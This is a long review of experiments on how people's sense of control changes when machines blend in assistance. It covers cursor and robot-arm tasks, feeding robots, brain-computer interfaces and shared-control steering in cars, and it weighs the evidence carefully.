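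Each student completed 60 trials and rated her control over the dot from 1 to 9 after each one. Longer delays lowered the ratings. With delays of 400 and 700 milliseconds, students finished faster and felt more in control when they had assistance, although the computer ignored an average of 43.5% and 50.4% of their key presses. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, it ignored 31.5%, and assistance didn't noticeably change their times or ratings. When the experimenters asked afterwards, only one student had noticed that the dot failed to respond to many commands while heading for the square.

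A statistical analysis suggested that assistance raised the ratings entirely by improving performance, with an effect of 0.13 through performance and a direct effect of 0.00. The comparator model alone would predict lower ratings when a computer ignores half of someone's commands. Prediction still mattered, though, because delay lowered the ratings mostly directly (−0.25) and less through performance (−0.11). With assistance at the 400-millisecond delay, students did about as well as they did without it at 100 milliseconds, or better, but felt less in control.

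The analysis can't prove that success caused the higher ratings, since the researchers measured both and controlled neither directly, and they did not ask students why they felt more in control. The students may also have been partly right to feel that way. With a long delay, it is easy to hold a key too long and overshoot. Ignoring the extra presses made the dot do what the student intended, much as filtering out a tremor makes a surgical tool move as the surgeon intends. But students lost the power to steer the dot away from the square once it was heading roughly towards it. They had no reason to discover this, since they were all trying to reach the square.

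### How much of the work can a machine take over?

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, increased the machine's share of control in steps. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer secretly reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. At 90% automation, a participant whose joystick put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre would see it 10 pixels away. The position she saw was a weighted average of her own and the correct one, with an assistance weight of 0.9.

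Participants felt more in control at 33% automation than when they moved the cursor entirely by themselves. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings of control did not differ reliably from those they gave with no automation. The ratings fell below that level only at 95% and at full automation, where the joystick had no effect. Participants' ratings of their own performance generally rose with automation across the whole range, even though recordings from one participant showed the joystick straying further from the target as the computer did more.

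The experiment made the deception hard to discover. The cursor stayed invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so nobody saw it start moving by itself. It also vanished whenever a participant stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so anyone who suspected the computer was steering could not let go and watch whether the cursor kept following the bar. People can do that with many real devices, so designers probably cannot rely on the 90% figure elsewhere. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary with the task, and suggest that it might come even later on a tanker, which responds so slowly that its operator can hardly predict the effect of each command.

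Ignorance of the help is only part of the explanation. Ueda and colleagues report that in an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), assistance still increased participants' sense of agency when they had been told about it. In a computer game by Metcalfe and Greene (2007), players used a mouse to move a box along a track, catching Xs and avoiding Os. In the "magic" condition, the game counted a hit when the box came near an X without touching it. Players' ratings of their own control rose with their scores, even when they knew that something else was largely responsible for the improvement.

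Wen and colleagues point to a weakness in that experiment. Except in the magic condition, players did better when the mouse was less erratic, so they may have felt more in control because they had more control. Inoue and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way. People can apparently know that a machine is helping them and still credit themselves with the success, perhaps because they know about the help in general but can't tell which of their movements it changed.

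### People miss help more often than hindrance

*Avatar error in your favor* (Delahaye, Blanke and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people notice a changed movement. Twenty people, one of whom stopped early, played a virtual-reality game in which buttons slid towards their fingers. They had to lift each finger as a button reached it. The game sped up until they made mistakes. Sometimes the software showed the avatar, the player's virtual body, moving a different finger from the one the player had lifted. This either corrected a mistake or turned a correct movement into a miss. Players had practised recognising these swaps and pressed a foot pedal whenever they noticed one.

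Players reported 46 of the 1,060 swaps that helped them (4.3%) and 737 of the 2,196 that hindered them (33.6%). The hindering swaps more often involved fingers that were further apart, which may have made them easier to see. But when only neighbouring fingers were involved, players still reported 4.3% of the helpful swaps and 31.2% of the hindering ones. Players were busy with the game and may have noticed some swaps without pressing the pedal, so the true rates could be higher.

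Players also made 1,766 mistakes that the software left alone. They pressed the pedal after 238 of these (13.5%), reporting a swap that had not happened. So they were about three times as likely to blame the software for a mistake of their own as to notice when it corrected one. This is consistent with people judging whether they caused something partly by whether it went well.

Experiments by Logan and Crump (2010), described by Delahaye and colleagues, found a similar pattern in typing. Skilled typists used a computer that corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted others. They tended to take credit for the corrections, and those who did not know that the computer might insert errors also blamed themselves for the ones it added. Typists detected about 85% of the inserted errors but only about 55% of the corrections. Delahaye and colleagues favour Logan and Crump's explanation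 that one process monitors the details of each finger movement and another checks whether the outcome fits the intention. When a correction satisfies the second check, people may accept the result as their own even though their fingers did something else.

This suggests that people who use autocorrection notice an unrepresentative sample of its changes. They are likely to remember the times the keyboard replaced a word they meant and to overlook many of the times it fixed a typo. They may therefore underestimate both how often it changes their words and how often it is right.

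### When help weakens the feeling

*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, by Coyle, Moore and colleagues, studied computer assistance with pointing a mouse. As Limerick and colleagues describe the experiment, participants moved a pointer to a target with different levels of assistance and clicked, and a tone followed. They then estimated the time between the click and the tone. Participants still showed intentional binding with mild assistance, but the effect fell significantly with medium and high assistance, even though the computer was carrying out their intentions correctly. They were aware that the level of help varied.

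The doubts about binding apply here too. But the click caused the tone at every level of assistance, so the usual alternative explanation, a weaker link between cause and effect, can't easily account for the drop. A difference in attention might explain it, because someone whose pointer drifts to the target with little effort may pay less attention to the click.

A similar experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan, which Limerick and colleagues also review, suggests that success can make up for some of the loss. Participants moved a joystick to a target and pulled a trigger while the researchers varied how much control the joystick gave them. Binding was weaker the more the machine had done, but only when participants missed the target.

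Collier and colleagues found a clearer loss with a real robot arm. They first explained to their 24 participants how the software mixed the two commands, showed them a diagram and let them practise with a dial that set α. They then removed the dial and asked participants to guide the arm to a small can ten times, in five pairs. After each pair, participants said which attempt had involved more assistance, or that the two were equal.

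When α differed by 0.1, most participants said the levels were equal. At differences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, more people answered correctly than not. Each person judged each difference only once, so the estimated threshold, between 0.1 and 0.2, is rough. On average, participants got three of the five pairs right. They knew about the assistance and were looking for it, so the test is weak evidence of what an unsuspecting user would notice. Someone can also tell that the second attempt involved more help than the first without knowing how far either departed from her command.

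After the second attempt in each pair, participants rated, for example, whether the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". Their sense of agency fell as α rose from 0 to 1. Statistical tests suggested that it fell mainly in the middle of the range, with little difference among very low values of α or among very high ones. This fits the geometry of blending, in which the user loses most control over direction just above α = 0.5. In this experiment, participants' sense of agency seems to have followed their actual control fairly well.

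Across 120 attempts, people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route (the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52). Collier and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between performance and the sense of agency. But α affected both, and the correlation doesn't show whether people who felt more in control at the same setting of α also took longer routes. In some attempts, the arm took a nearly direct path and the person still rated their sense of agency above neutral.

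Participants then used the dial to choose their own α while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was at or close to 0.5 in 53.6% of 192 attempts, around 1 in 20.3% and 0 in 4.7%. In two thirds of attempts, participants did not touch the dial after the start. The dial began at 0.5 every time, which Collier and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced people's choices. They also suspect that adjusting it while steering was too demanding. The popularity of 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that people wanted an equal mixture. The settings near 1 are more informative because participants had to turn the dial to reach them. In about a fifth of attempts, they chose to let the machine do nearly all the steering, even though such settings had produced a low sense of agency in the earlier test.

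### Why the results differ

At α = 0.9, people controlling the cursor felt about as much in control as they did without help, while people controlling the robot arm had already lost much of that feeling at lower values. This may be partly because of how easily each group could predict the effect of a command. The robot arm moved through open space at no more than 10 centimetres a second, so a participant who pushed left could see whether it went left. The cursor followed a target that kept changing direction, and participants never saw where it would have been without help. In the dot experiment, a delay of at least 400 milliseconds similarly made it hard to connect a key press with a turn.

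Difficulty also matters because an improvement that people don't notice or care about is unlikely to make them feel more in control. Without help, people did badly at the dot task when the delays were long, so assistance gave them an obvious success to credit to themselves. With the robot arm, assistance mainly shortened the path, which mattered to the researchers but perhaps not to people who could reach the can either way.

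Assistance also seems to weaken people's sense of agency less when the machine does what they were about to do. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 19 young men drove a simulated car at about 60 km/h. Another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, software that the drivers had not been told about began braking 100 milliseconds after the other car started slowing, whether or not they touched the pedal. Drivers took about 700 milliseconds to brake by themselves, so in those trials their car had already slowed by roughly 11 km/h when they did.

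The drivers rated their control over the car's speed above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition, with no significant difference between assisted and manual braking. They rated their own driving higher when the car had helped, and they kept a steadier speed afterwards. The researchers think the drivers still felt in control because the software shared their intention and only carried it out sooner and more smoothly. But they had designed the situation so that braking was the only sensible response, and did not test a car that braked when the driver wanted to accelerate. With 19 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small drop in felt control. The simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel the car brake before they braked themselves, as they might on a real road.

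The software always steered the robot arm straight toward the can, but a person might have preferred another route, such as raising the hand before moving it forward. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between each participant's command and the arm's actual direction. Larger average angles went with a lower sense of agency, as the comparator model predicts.

What people know about the machine also affects what they notice. In a virtual-reality experiment by Burns and colleagues, cited by Delahaye and colleagues, the software gradually rotated participants' virtual arms away from their real ones. People who had no warning could miss a rotation of 45°, but those who expected it missed rotations only up to about 18°. The participants with the robot arm had received a detailed explanation, while those with the dot, the cursor and the car had not. Knowledge can't explain the whole difference,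 because Inoue and colleagues' participants felt more in control even after hearing about the help. A general warning may matter less than being able to see each change.

This explanation of the results is plausible but not established, because no experiment has varied delay, difficulty, agreement and visibility together. It suggests that people are worst at noticing a machine's contribution when the task is hard, the machine is fast and the result is what they wanted. Those are also the conditions in which engineers have the best reasons to provide assistance.

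### What the feeling is worth as evidence

Feeling in control is weak evidence of having control. The people who tracked the bar at 90% automation felt about as much in control as they did without help, although their joystick determined only a tenth of the cursor's distance from the centre. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, write that such illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems. They see an ethical problem in deliberately creating these illusions but also a possible benefit, because an operator who feels involved may pay more attention and take over more easily when the system fails.

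Not feeling in control is also weak evidence that a machine intervened. Players in the finger game reported interference from the software after mistakes that were entirely their own. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, which Limerick and colleagues review, people who shared a task with a computer showed no intentional binding even when they knew they had caused the tone. A driver who says the car took over may be right, or she may have steered badly herself.

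## What do users of assistive robots and brain implants gain and give up?

People who cannot lift a spoon have more at stake in shared autonomy than students steering a dot across a screen. Disabled users who refuse the machine's help may have to wait for another person to do the task, and then they control even less of it.

The gains can be large. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* reports a trial with 15 people with profound motor deficits, 13 of whom could not raise either hand against gravity. On a standard 57-point test of arm function, their median score was 3 using their own bodies, and they averaged 17 when operating a robot remotely. That gain exceeds 12 points, a conservative estimate of the smallest improvement that matters to a patient. They still had trouble picking up a marble with the robot.

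*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that fed eight people with motor impairments and succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. On average, the participants rated the robot 4.75 out of 5 for comfort and 4.5 for independence, compared with 2.88 and 3.25 for their usual way of being fed. The one failure happened when a participant pressed the stop button by accident. A count of completed attempts would probably also record a failure if someone pressed the button because she had eaten enough yogurt, even though she would be exercising control.

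Some people also want to depend less on carers. In interviews for *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, seven participants expected a home robot to let them do what they wanted when they wanted, without waiting for anyone. One said that having assistants in the house felt like being at work, because of the need to stay pleasant, and that it would be easier to relax around a robot. Someone who feels this way might reasonably give up some control over how a robot's arm moves if the robot lets her decide more of her day.

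### The marshmallow problem

Most studies of physically assistive robots test a single level of autonomy, as *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* points out, so they can't show what users would give up by accepting more help. Javdani and colleagues compared four levels in an eating task. Participants used a joystick to position a robot arm's fork above one of three bites of food, then held down a button to have the arm spear the bite and serve it to them.

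In the first condition, the user steered the fork alone. In the second, the software blended its commands with the user's once it had predicted with enough confidence which bite the user wanted. In the third, hindsight optimisation helped from the start by moving towards all the likely bites. In the fourth, the robot did everything, including choosing the bite. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and analysed results from 22, because one had not understood the instructions. Each person made five attempts with each method. Participants knew that the robot might help or take over completely, but the researchers never explained the methods.

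Full autonomy was the fastest, followed by hindsight optimisation, which also had a higher success rate than blending or direct control. Blending was no faster than direct control, because for 69% of the time the software's estimate of the goal was too uncertain for it to help. By the time it started helping, the participant had usually finished the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards.

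Participants felt less in control at each step from direct control to full autonomy, but they didn't consistently prefer the methods that gave them more control or worked faster. They liked hindsight optimisation more than blending and ranked it higher, so they were willing to give up some control for help that came when they needed it. On average, they also ranked direct control, the most laborious method, above both blending and full autonomy, though those differences could be due to chance. Many disliked full autonomy because they couldn't choose the food. One participant called it "fastest and easiest" but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Another said full autonomy "made me feel inadequate".

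The score for full autonomy does not reflect that complaint. With the other three methods, participants said aloud which bite they wanted, and the researchers counted an attempt as successful if they got it. With full autonomy nobody named a bite, so success can only have meant picking up any piece of food. Even by this easier standard, full autonomy did no better than hindsight optimisation. The camera sometimes gave the wrong position for a bite, and people who still had the joystick could adjust the fork, though they had to work against software that kept moving it back to the wrong spot.

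An easier task produced a different preference. In the experiment with the canteen, the block and the cup, ten people with experience in robotics used blending and hindsight optimisation. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and knew it, but they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation). With so few people, this preference may be chance. One participant learned to work faster with hindsight optimisation but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Recordings showed that people who preferred blending had often pushed against the arm's movements under hindsight optimisation. The arm was going to the right object by a route they would not have taken.

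Participants in the eating task also judged failures differently depending on who was steering. Eight people had a failed attempt under full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen failed at least once while steering alone, but only two commented on their own performance, while others blamed the system, the joystick or their viewing angle. With the two shared methods, participants didn't blame the software even when it had aligned the fork wrongly. If that is typical, designers who rely on complaints will hear about fewer of the software's mistakes when control is shared than when the software acts alone.

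### Satisfied with doing it the slow way

All the participants in the eating task could have picked up a marshmallow by hand. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), Kim, Hazlett and colleagues studied ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not grasp any of the six test objects without help. The researchers randomly assigned them to manual or automatic control of a robotic arm. The manual group moved and rotated the robot's hand with separate commands for each direction. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. Both groups fetched objects from a high shelf and a low one in three weekly sessions with an occupational therapist.

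The automatic group finished faster and with fewer clicks, but the manual group was slightly more satisfied. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3 that rates a device's effect on the user's life. In interviews afterwards, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge when they steered it themselves.

*Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) cites this research as showing that patients wanted manual control even though it took more effort. It suggests that manual control gives people whose disabilities limit what they can do a way to regain autonomy and a sense of competence. That may be true, but the 2010 figures only weakly support it. Each participant used only one mode, so nobody chose between them. Scores in the automatic group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.67, and Kim and colleagues report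 no test of whether the gap of 0.19 was more than chance. The manual group scored higher on competence and adaptability but lower on self-esteem (1.70 against 1.90), which doesn't fit well with the idea that steering restores people's pride. Javdani and colleagues also note that completion times were indistinguishable in the later journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012). If so, manual control may have had few drawbacks besides the extra effort.

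Needing more clicks correlated strongly with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (−0.90) but only weakly in the manual group (−0.30). These figures also come from a handful of people, but they fit how participants in the eating task judged failures. People seem to forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. An automatic arm may have to work nearly perfectly to satisfy users as much as a manual one they operate badly.

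In this study, people who used the automatic mode gave up control of the movement but kept control of the goal, because they still chose the object. They were nearly as satisfied as the manual group. The people who wanted the marshmallow had lost control of both the movement and the goal.

### Control through programming

A robot can act alone and still follow its user's wishes if the user has taught it what to do. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one was operated remotely by the user. After reading each description, respondents answered six questions on a five-point scale, including how much control they would have and how well they could predict the results.

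The researchers' statistical model separates the effect of autonomous operation from the effect of involving a third party. They counted the fully autonomous robot as involving a third party because its manufacturer writes the program. Autonomous operation lowered the expected sense of agency by 0.865 points, and a third party lowered it by 1.996. When both apply, the combined drop is 0.980 points smaller than the sum of the two. Compared with the robot the user operates, the expected sense of agency is therefore 0.87 points lower for the robot she programs, 1.88 lower for the fully autonomous one and 2.00 lower for the professionally operated one.

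These respondents apparently objected more to someone else deciding how a machine would act than to the machine acting by itself. A user might therefore feel more in control, without steering any more than she does now, if she could choose how much the machine does on its own or teach the arm her own way of reaching for a cup.

However, in the description of the user-programmed robot, its user could also take over with a controller if she didn't like what it was doing. The description of the fully autonomous robot included no such option. Respondents may have valued the chance to intervene as much as the chance to teach. All 21 respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 18 were women. The researchers recruited them at an American university and did not select them for needing a robot. They had little experience of using robots and rated machines they had seen only in a short video and a few lines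 of text. The results therefore show how people expect to feel, which may differ from how they would feel after a month of correcting a robot they had taught badly.

The respondents also ranked the robots for different household tasks. They wanted more control when a mistake would be serious, such as when the robot prepared a snack for a child with allergies. In those cases, their preference for programming the robot themselves or leaving it to a professional depended partly on whether they trusted the professional. Yang and colleagues conclude from earlier research on feeding and navigation that users don't want fully autonomous robots because they prefer to be in control at certain points in the robot's movement. A person being fed might care a lot about which bite comes next and when it reaches her mouth, but very little about the angle of the fork on the way.

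### When the command is mostly noise

A joystick gives the software a fairly clear command. Brain signals are much harder to interpret because, as Farhadi and colleagues point out, they are complex, noisy and highly variable. The software therefore has to rely more on its prior assumptions about what the user wants.

In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a brain-machine interface that uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes in a cap. EEG avoids the risks of surgery, but its signal is poor. They tested the system with three people without impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. To move a cursor, he tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still, and the software translated the resulting brain activity into speed and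 direction. Additional software, the "copilot", infers which goal the user is trying to reach and helps the user get there.

In the first task, the man had to move the cursor to each of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second. Without the copilot, he reached a median of 88% of the targets, taking about ten seconds for each. With it, he reached targets 3.9 times as fast, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, while the other participants improved by a factor of 2.1. The researchers had trained the copilot to move the cursor towards one of the possible targets, so a user who wanted to stop between two of them would presumably have had to steer against it.

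The second task used a robot arm above a table with four blocks and four crosses. A camera located them, and the arm automatically picked up any block within 2.54 centimetres of its hand, then put it down when the hand came equally close to a cross. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the results for moving one block to one cross. The paralysed man failed in all 32 attempts without the copilot and succeeded in ten with it. The other three participants together went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63.

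Ten successes in 32 attempts is a modest result, but it was probably not luck. Choosing a block and a cross at random would get both right about twice in 32 attempts, since the odds are one in 16. The man's brain signals must have contributed something, although he never succeeded without the copilot.

He did much better when he could correct mistakes. In the short task, an attempt ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere. In a longer version, he moved all four blocks in a set order and could move a misplaced block again. This took him about six and a half minutes with the copilot, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports his success rate on the longer task as 93%. He made only seven attempts, so this is most likely the share of blocks that ended up in the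 right place, 26 out of 28.

This gave him a real check on the machine, but only after it had acted. The arm closed its hand without waiting for his approval, and once it picked up the wrong block. He could see the mistake and undo it in a few seconds, but the same kind of mistake with a full cup of coffee could be much worse. In the eating task, by contrast, the fork stayed above the food until the participant held down the button.

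Because the researchers assigned the goals, they could check whether the arm had moved the right block. Javdani and colleagues could do the same when participants named a bite in advance. A task score can therefore show that a person got what she wanted if somebody recorded the goal separately. At home, usually nobody does, and a user too tired to object may eat the wrong bite.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who commented on the work for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), said the copilot reduces mental effort "without taking control away from the user". He noted that the study involved only one patient and did not simulate everyday activities. His claim about control seems right for a user who wants one of the four blocks, but less clearly right for someone with a goal the software doesn't recognise. Lee and colleagues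 write that in a task without definite goals, such as drawing freely, their system would work like an ordinary brain-computer interface. The user would then keep control but lose the help, and with a signal this poor she might be able to do very little. But if there were blocks on the table and she only wanted to push one aside, the arm would pick the block up as soon as it came close.

### Speaking through a decoder

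Anyone watching can see a robotic arm pick up the wrong block, but when software turns brain activity into speech, other people may not notice a wrong word, because only the speaker knows which words he meant.

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which had also made his speech very hard to understand. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that controls speech. As he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. Language models then work out the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, much as autocorrect does with typed letters.

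Before the implant, he communicated at six or seven words a minute, either through people who had learned to interpret his speech or by typing with a head-controlled mouse. With the implant he averaged 56. Over nearly two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours, talked with family and friends, and kept a full-time job. Once the researchers no longer had to be present, he used it on 364 of 397 days. His continued choice of the implant over his other options is better evidence of its value to him than any measure of how he felt about each movement.

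Unlike the arm's user, the man also has a pause in which to check the software's work before using it. The words appear on a screen as he tries to say them, and he can correct them with his eyes or a cursor when he has finished. He then rates their accuracy and decides whether to have a synthetic voice read them aloud or to type them into his computer. He can also spell out a word, change the cursor's speed and sensitivity, turn off a profanity filter and stop the system from recording him.

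He rated 92% of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct. Of all the sentences, 53.3% were right immediately, 12.9% were right after he corrected them, and 26.1% were mostly correct. He counted a sentence as mostly correct if about two thirds of its words were right, so this group included sentences such as "very decision because you will see so many jokes". He left mistakes in about a third of his sentences. Correcting them takes time, and a friend can often guess the meaning. Long sentences also lowered his ratings, because a single wrong word kept a sentence from being rated "correct".

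When the researchers gave him sentences to repeat, they could compare the output with the original, and the latest decoder got more than 99% of the words right. They had no such comparison for his own conversations, so they asked him to rate the output strictly, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats". He had a reason to be accurate because the ratings helped to improve the decoder, and he reported pressing the wrong rating button for fewer than 1% of sentences. His ratings are about as reliable as self-reports get, but they depend on his noticing every change. Skilled typists missed many of the corrections that a computer made to their words, and he could similarly miss it when the decoder substitutes a more common phrase that means nearly what he intended. Since the software learns from sentences he confirms, an error he overlooks might also become more likely in future.

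Even the buttons he uses to check the text involve some assistance. A feature called "magnetization" pulls the gaze cursor slightly towards the centre of nearby buttons. This makes them easier to select, but it also alters his gaze input without notifying him. If it pulls the cursor to the wrong button, he can usually see the mistake and try again.

Listeners have less information than the user about which words are his. He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct". Since he had a separate rating for a single wrong word, at least two of those words were probably not his, but the sentence is grammatical, so a listener couldn't tell which ones.

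## Who is steering when a car corrects its driver?

Unlike someone listening to a speech decoder, a driver can often feel the machine's corrections through the steering wheel. But some corrections don't act through the wheel, and drivers often misunderstand how their cars will respond when they steer.

### From the brakes to the steering wheel

Electronic stability control works through the brakes. Sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel and how fast the car is rotating. If a driver turns left on a wet bend and the car keeps sliding straight ahead, the software brakes a wheel on the inside of the bend to swing the car round. The software doesn't move the steering wheel, though the driver may hear the brakes or see a light flash on the dashboard. It makes the car follow the direction she chose as far as the tyres' grip allows, which gives her more effective control, as the tremor filter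 does for a surgeon.

When a car is about to cross a lane marking, lane-departure prevention brings it back by turning the wheel slightly or braking on one side. The software has to infer whether the driver is drifting or means to leave the lane. It usually treats the indicator as a sign that she means to, and doesn't intervene. A driver who swerves round a pothole without signalling may feel the wheel push back.

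Continuous lane centring keeps turning the wheel as long as the driver has it switched on. Partial automation combines it with adaptive cruise control, which regulates the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must still watch the road and correct mistakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research organisation funded by American insurers, reports that most people leave crash-avoidance features on all the time because they rarely notice them, but turn on partial automation only occasionally.

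Steer-by-wire removes the shaft between the steering wheel and the front wheels. A sensor reads the driver's command, software calculates how far to turn the front wheels, and a separate motor gives the steering wheel its resistance. In an ordinary car, a lane assistant that turns the front wheels usually turns the steering wheel too. With steer-by-wire, the front wheels could turn by two degrees while the steering wheel stayed still. The driver feels the correction through the steering wheel only if the designers choose to pass it on. If they don't, and no light or sound announces it, the correction is a silent modification, which she can detect only from the car's movement and might attribute to the road surface or her own steering.

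### One correction, shared or traded

Suppose a driver is overtaking on a country road, and her car's software has failed to detect a motorcyclist on her right. The motor begins to turn the steering wheel towards him with a twisting force of 1 newton metre, and she pushes the wheel the other way.

Under haptic shared control, the two forces add up. If she also pushes with 1 newton metre, the wheel stays still, ignoring the steering's own resistance. If she pushes with 1.5, it turns left with the remaining 0.5. She can feel which way the motor is pushing and how hard, but she must keep pushing for as long as it does. If she relaxes, the car turns towards the motorcyclist again.

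Under traded control, the motor stops steering as soon as she pushes hard enough. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.2 newton metres in its simulator, roughly the twist from a 100-gram weight hanging on one side of a steering wheel 40 centimetres across. Her push of 1 newton metre therefore turns the wheel unopposed. Once her push has stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the motor gradually takes over again. If its planned path still leads to the motorcyclist, she has to intervene a second time.

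Traded control immediately gives the driver full control over direction, but no help while she has it. The motor also starts turning the wheel again after a second of light touch, even if she is applying almost no force because she has straightened the car and is happy with its direction. Shared control keeps helping while she steers, but her effective control depends on whether she can overpower the motor. If she can't, her control is only nominal, however firmly she holds the wheel.

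Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, call these two approaches blending and switching. They describe blending as dominant and warn that frequent switches of authority can reduce driver satisfaction and worsen the car's performance.

### Overtaking with a faulty assistant

George and colleagues compared the two modes in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and controlled only the steering as the car travelled along a winding two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. Slower traffic repeatedly forced them to overtake in the opposite lane, where other vehicles were coming towards them.

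Each person drove once without assistance and then eight times with it, four times in each mode, in random order. In every assisted drive, the software at some point steered into a motorcyclist's path without an alarm, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The researchers had warned participants that the system might make dangerous mistakes and that they would need to intervene. After each assisted drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including statements about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

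Drivers reacted faster and intervened more often under shared control than under traded control. Both differences were large, at more than 1.3 standard deviations, but they may come partly from how the researchers measured them. Under traded control, a reaction began when the driver's push switched the motor off. Under shared control, it began when driver and motor first pushed against each other, which could happen when someone held the wheel steady as the motor started to turn it. The researchers also counted a new intervention each time this opposition began, which could happen many times under shared control while the motor kept working, whereas under traded control the motor stops pushing once the driver takes over.

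Two other measures avoid this problem. Under shared control, drivers' strongest pushes were gentler, and they kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in time to collision was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The modes did not differ clearly in how smoothly the car moved or in how much driver and motor pushed against each other overall.

The researchers also tested 15 predictions about how drivers' ratings would relate to their behaviour, and only one held. The more a driver and the motor had pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions. Neither mode actually took the driver's intentions into account, because the software followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues conclude that a designer may be able to make drivers feel understood just by tuning how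 the steering responds.

George and colleagues had expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control. Drivers who feel in control may become complacent and react late. The researchers doubt this explanation because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their statistical model accounts for the difference between the modes, so complacency could still explain slow reactions within each mode. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control.

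If the pattern is real, a driver may feel most in control when she has left herself the least time to act. But it could also be chance, since about half of experiments that test 15 predictions would produce at least one significant result by luck alone. This result (p = 0.014) is also much less secure than the one about feeling understood (p = 0.001).

In an exploratory analysis, drivers rated shared control higher than traded control for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety, and trust. They felt about equally responsible in both modes, but their comments suggest that either could weaken this feeling. One participant felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force certain moves, and another when traded control left them nothing to do.

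The participants were mostly students and academics, many with little experience of automated cars. George and colleagues therefore treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers. They also kept both modes deliberately simple, whereas a real car with traded control might sound an alarm. The driver was always right about the motorcyclist, so they did not test what happens when the car detects something the driver has missed.

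### What owners believe about their cars

Cars on the road already differ in much the same way. For *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles who regularly used partial automation. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems kept centring the car while the driver steered within the lane, which the researchers call cooperative steering. The Tesla and GM systems stopped centring the car when the driver steered. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a Tesla driver then had to switch the system back on. The GM system could restart by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

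The researchers showed owners a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, then asked how their own car would respond. In all four groups, most people said the steering support would stay on, and only a small minority thought it would switch off completely. Most Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong about who would be steering after they moved over to give a lorry more room. They would be relying on steering support that had stopped, whereas people in the laboratory experiments often failed to notice help they were getting.

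Many owners also misunderstood when they could drive hands-free. Forty-five per cent of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought their systems let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although both systems required hands on the wheel. GM's system did let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, but 59% of its owners thought it was not designed for long periods of hands-free driving.

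The design still seemed to affect what owners said they would do. In one video, the car passed a pickup and trailer that were touching the nearest lane line. In another, the pickup first weaved in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. On an empty road, there was no clear difference.

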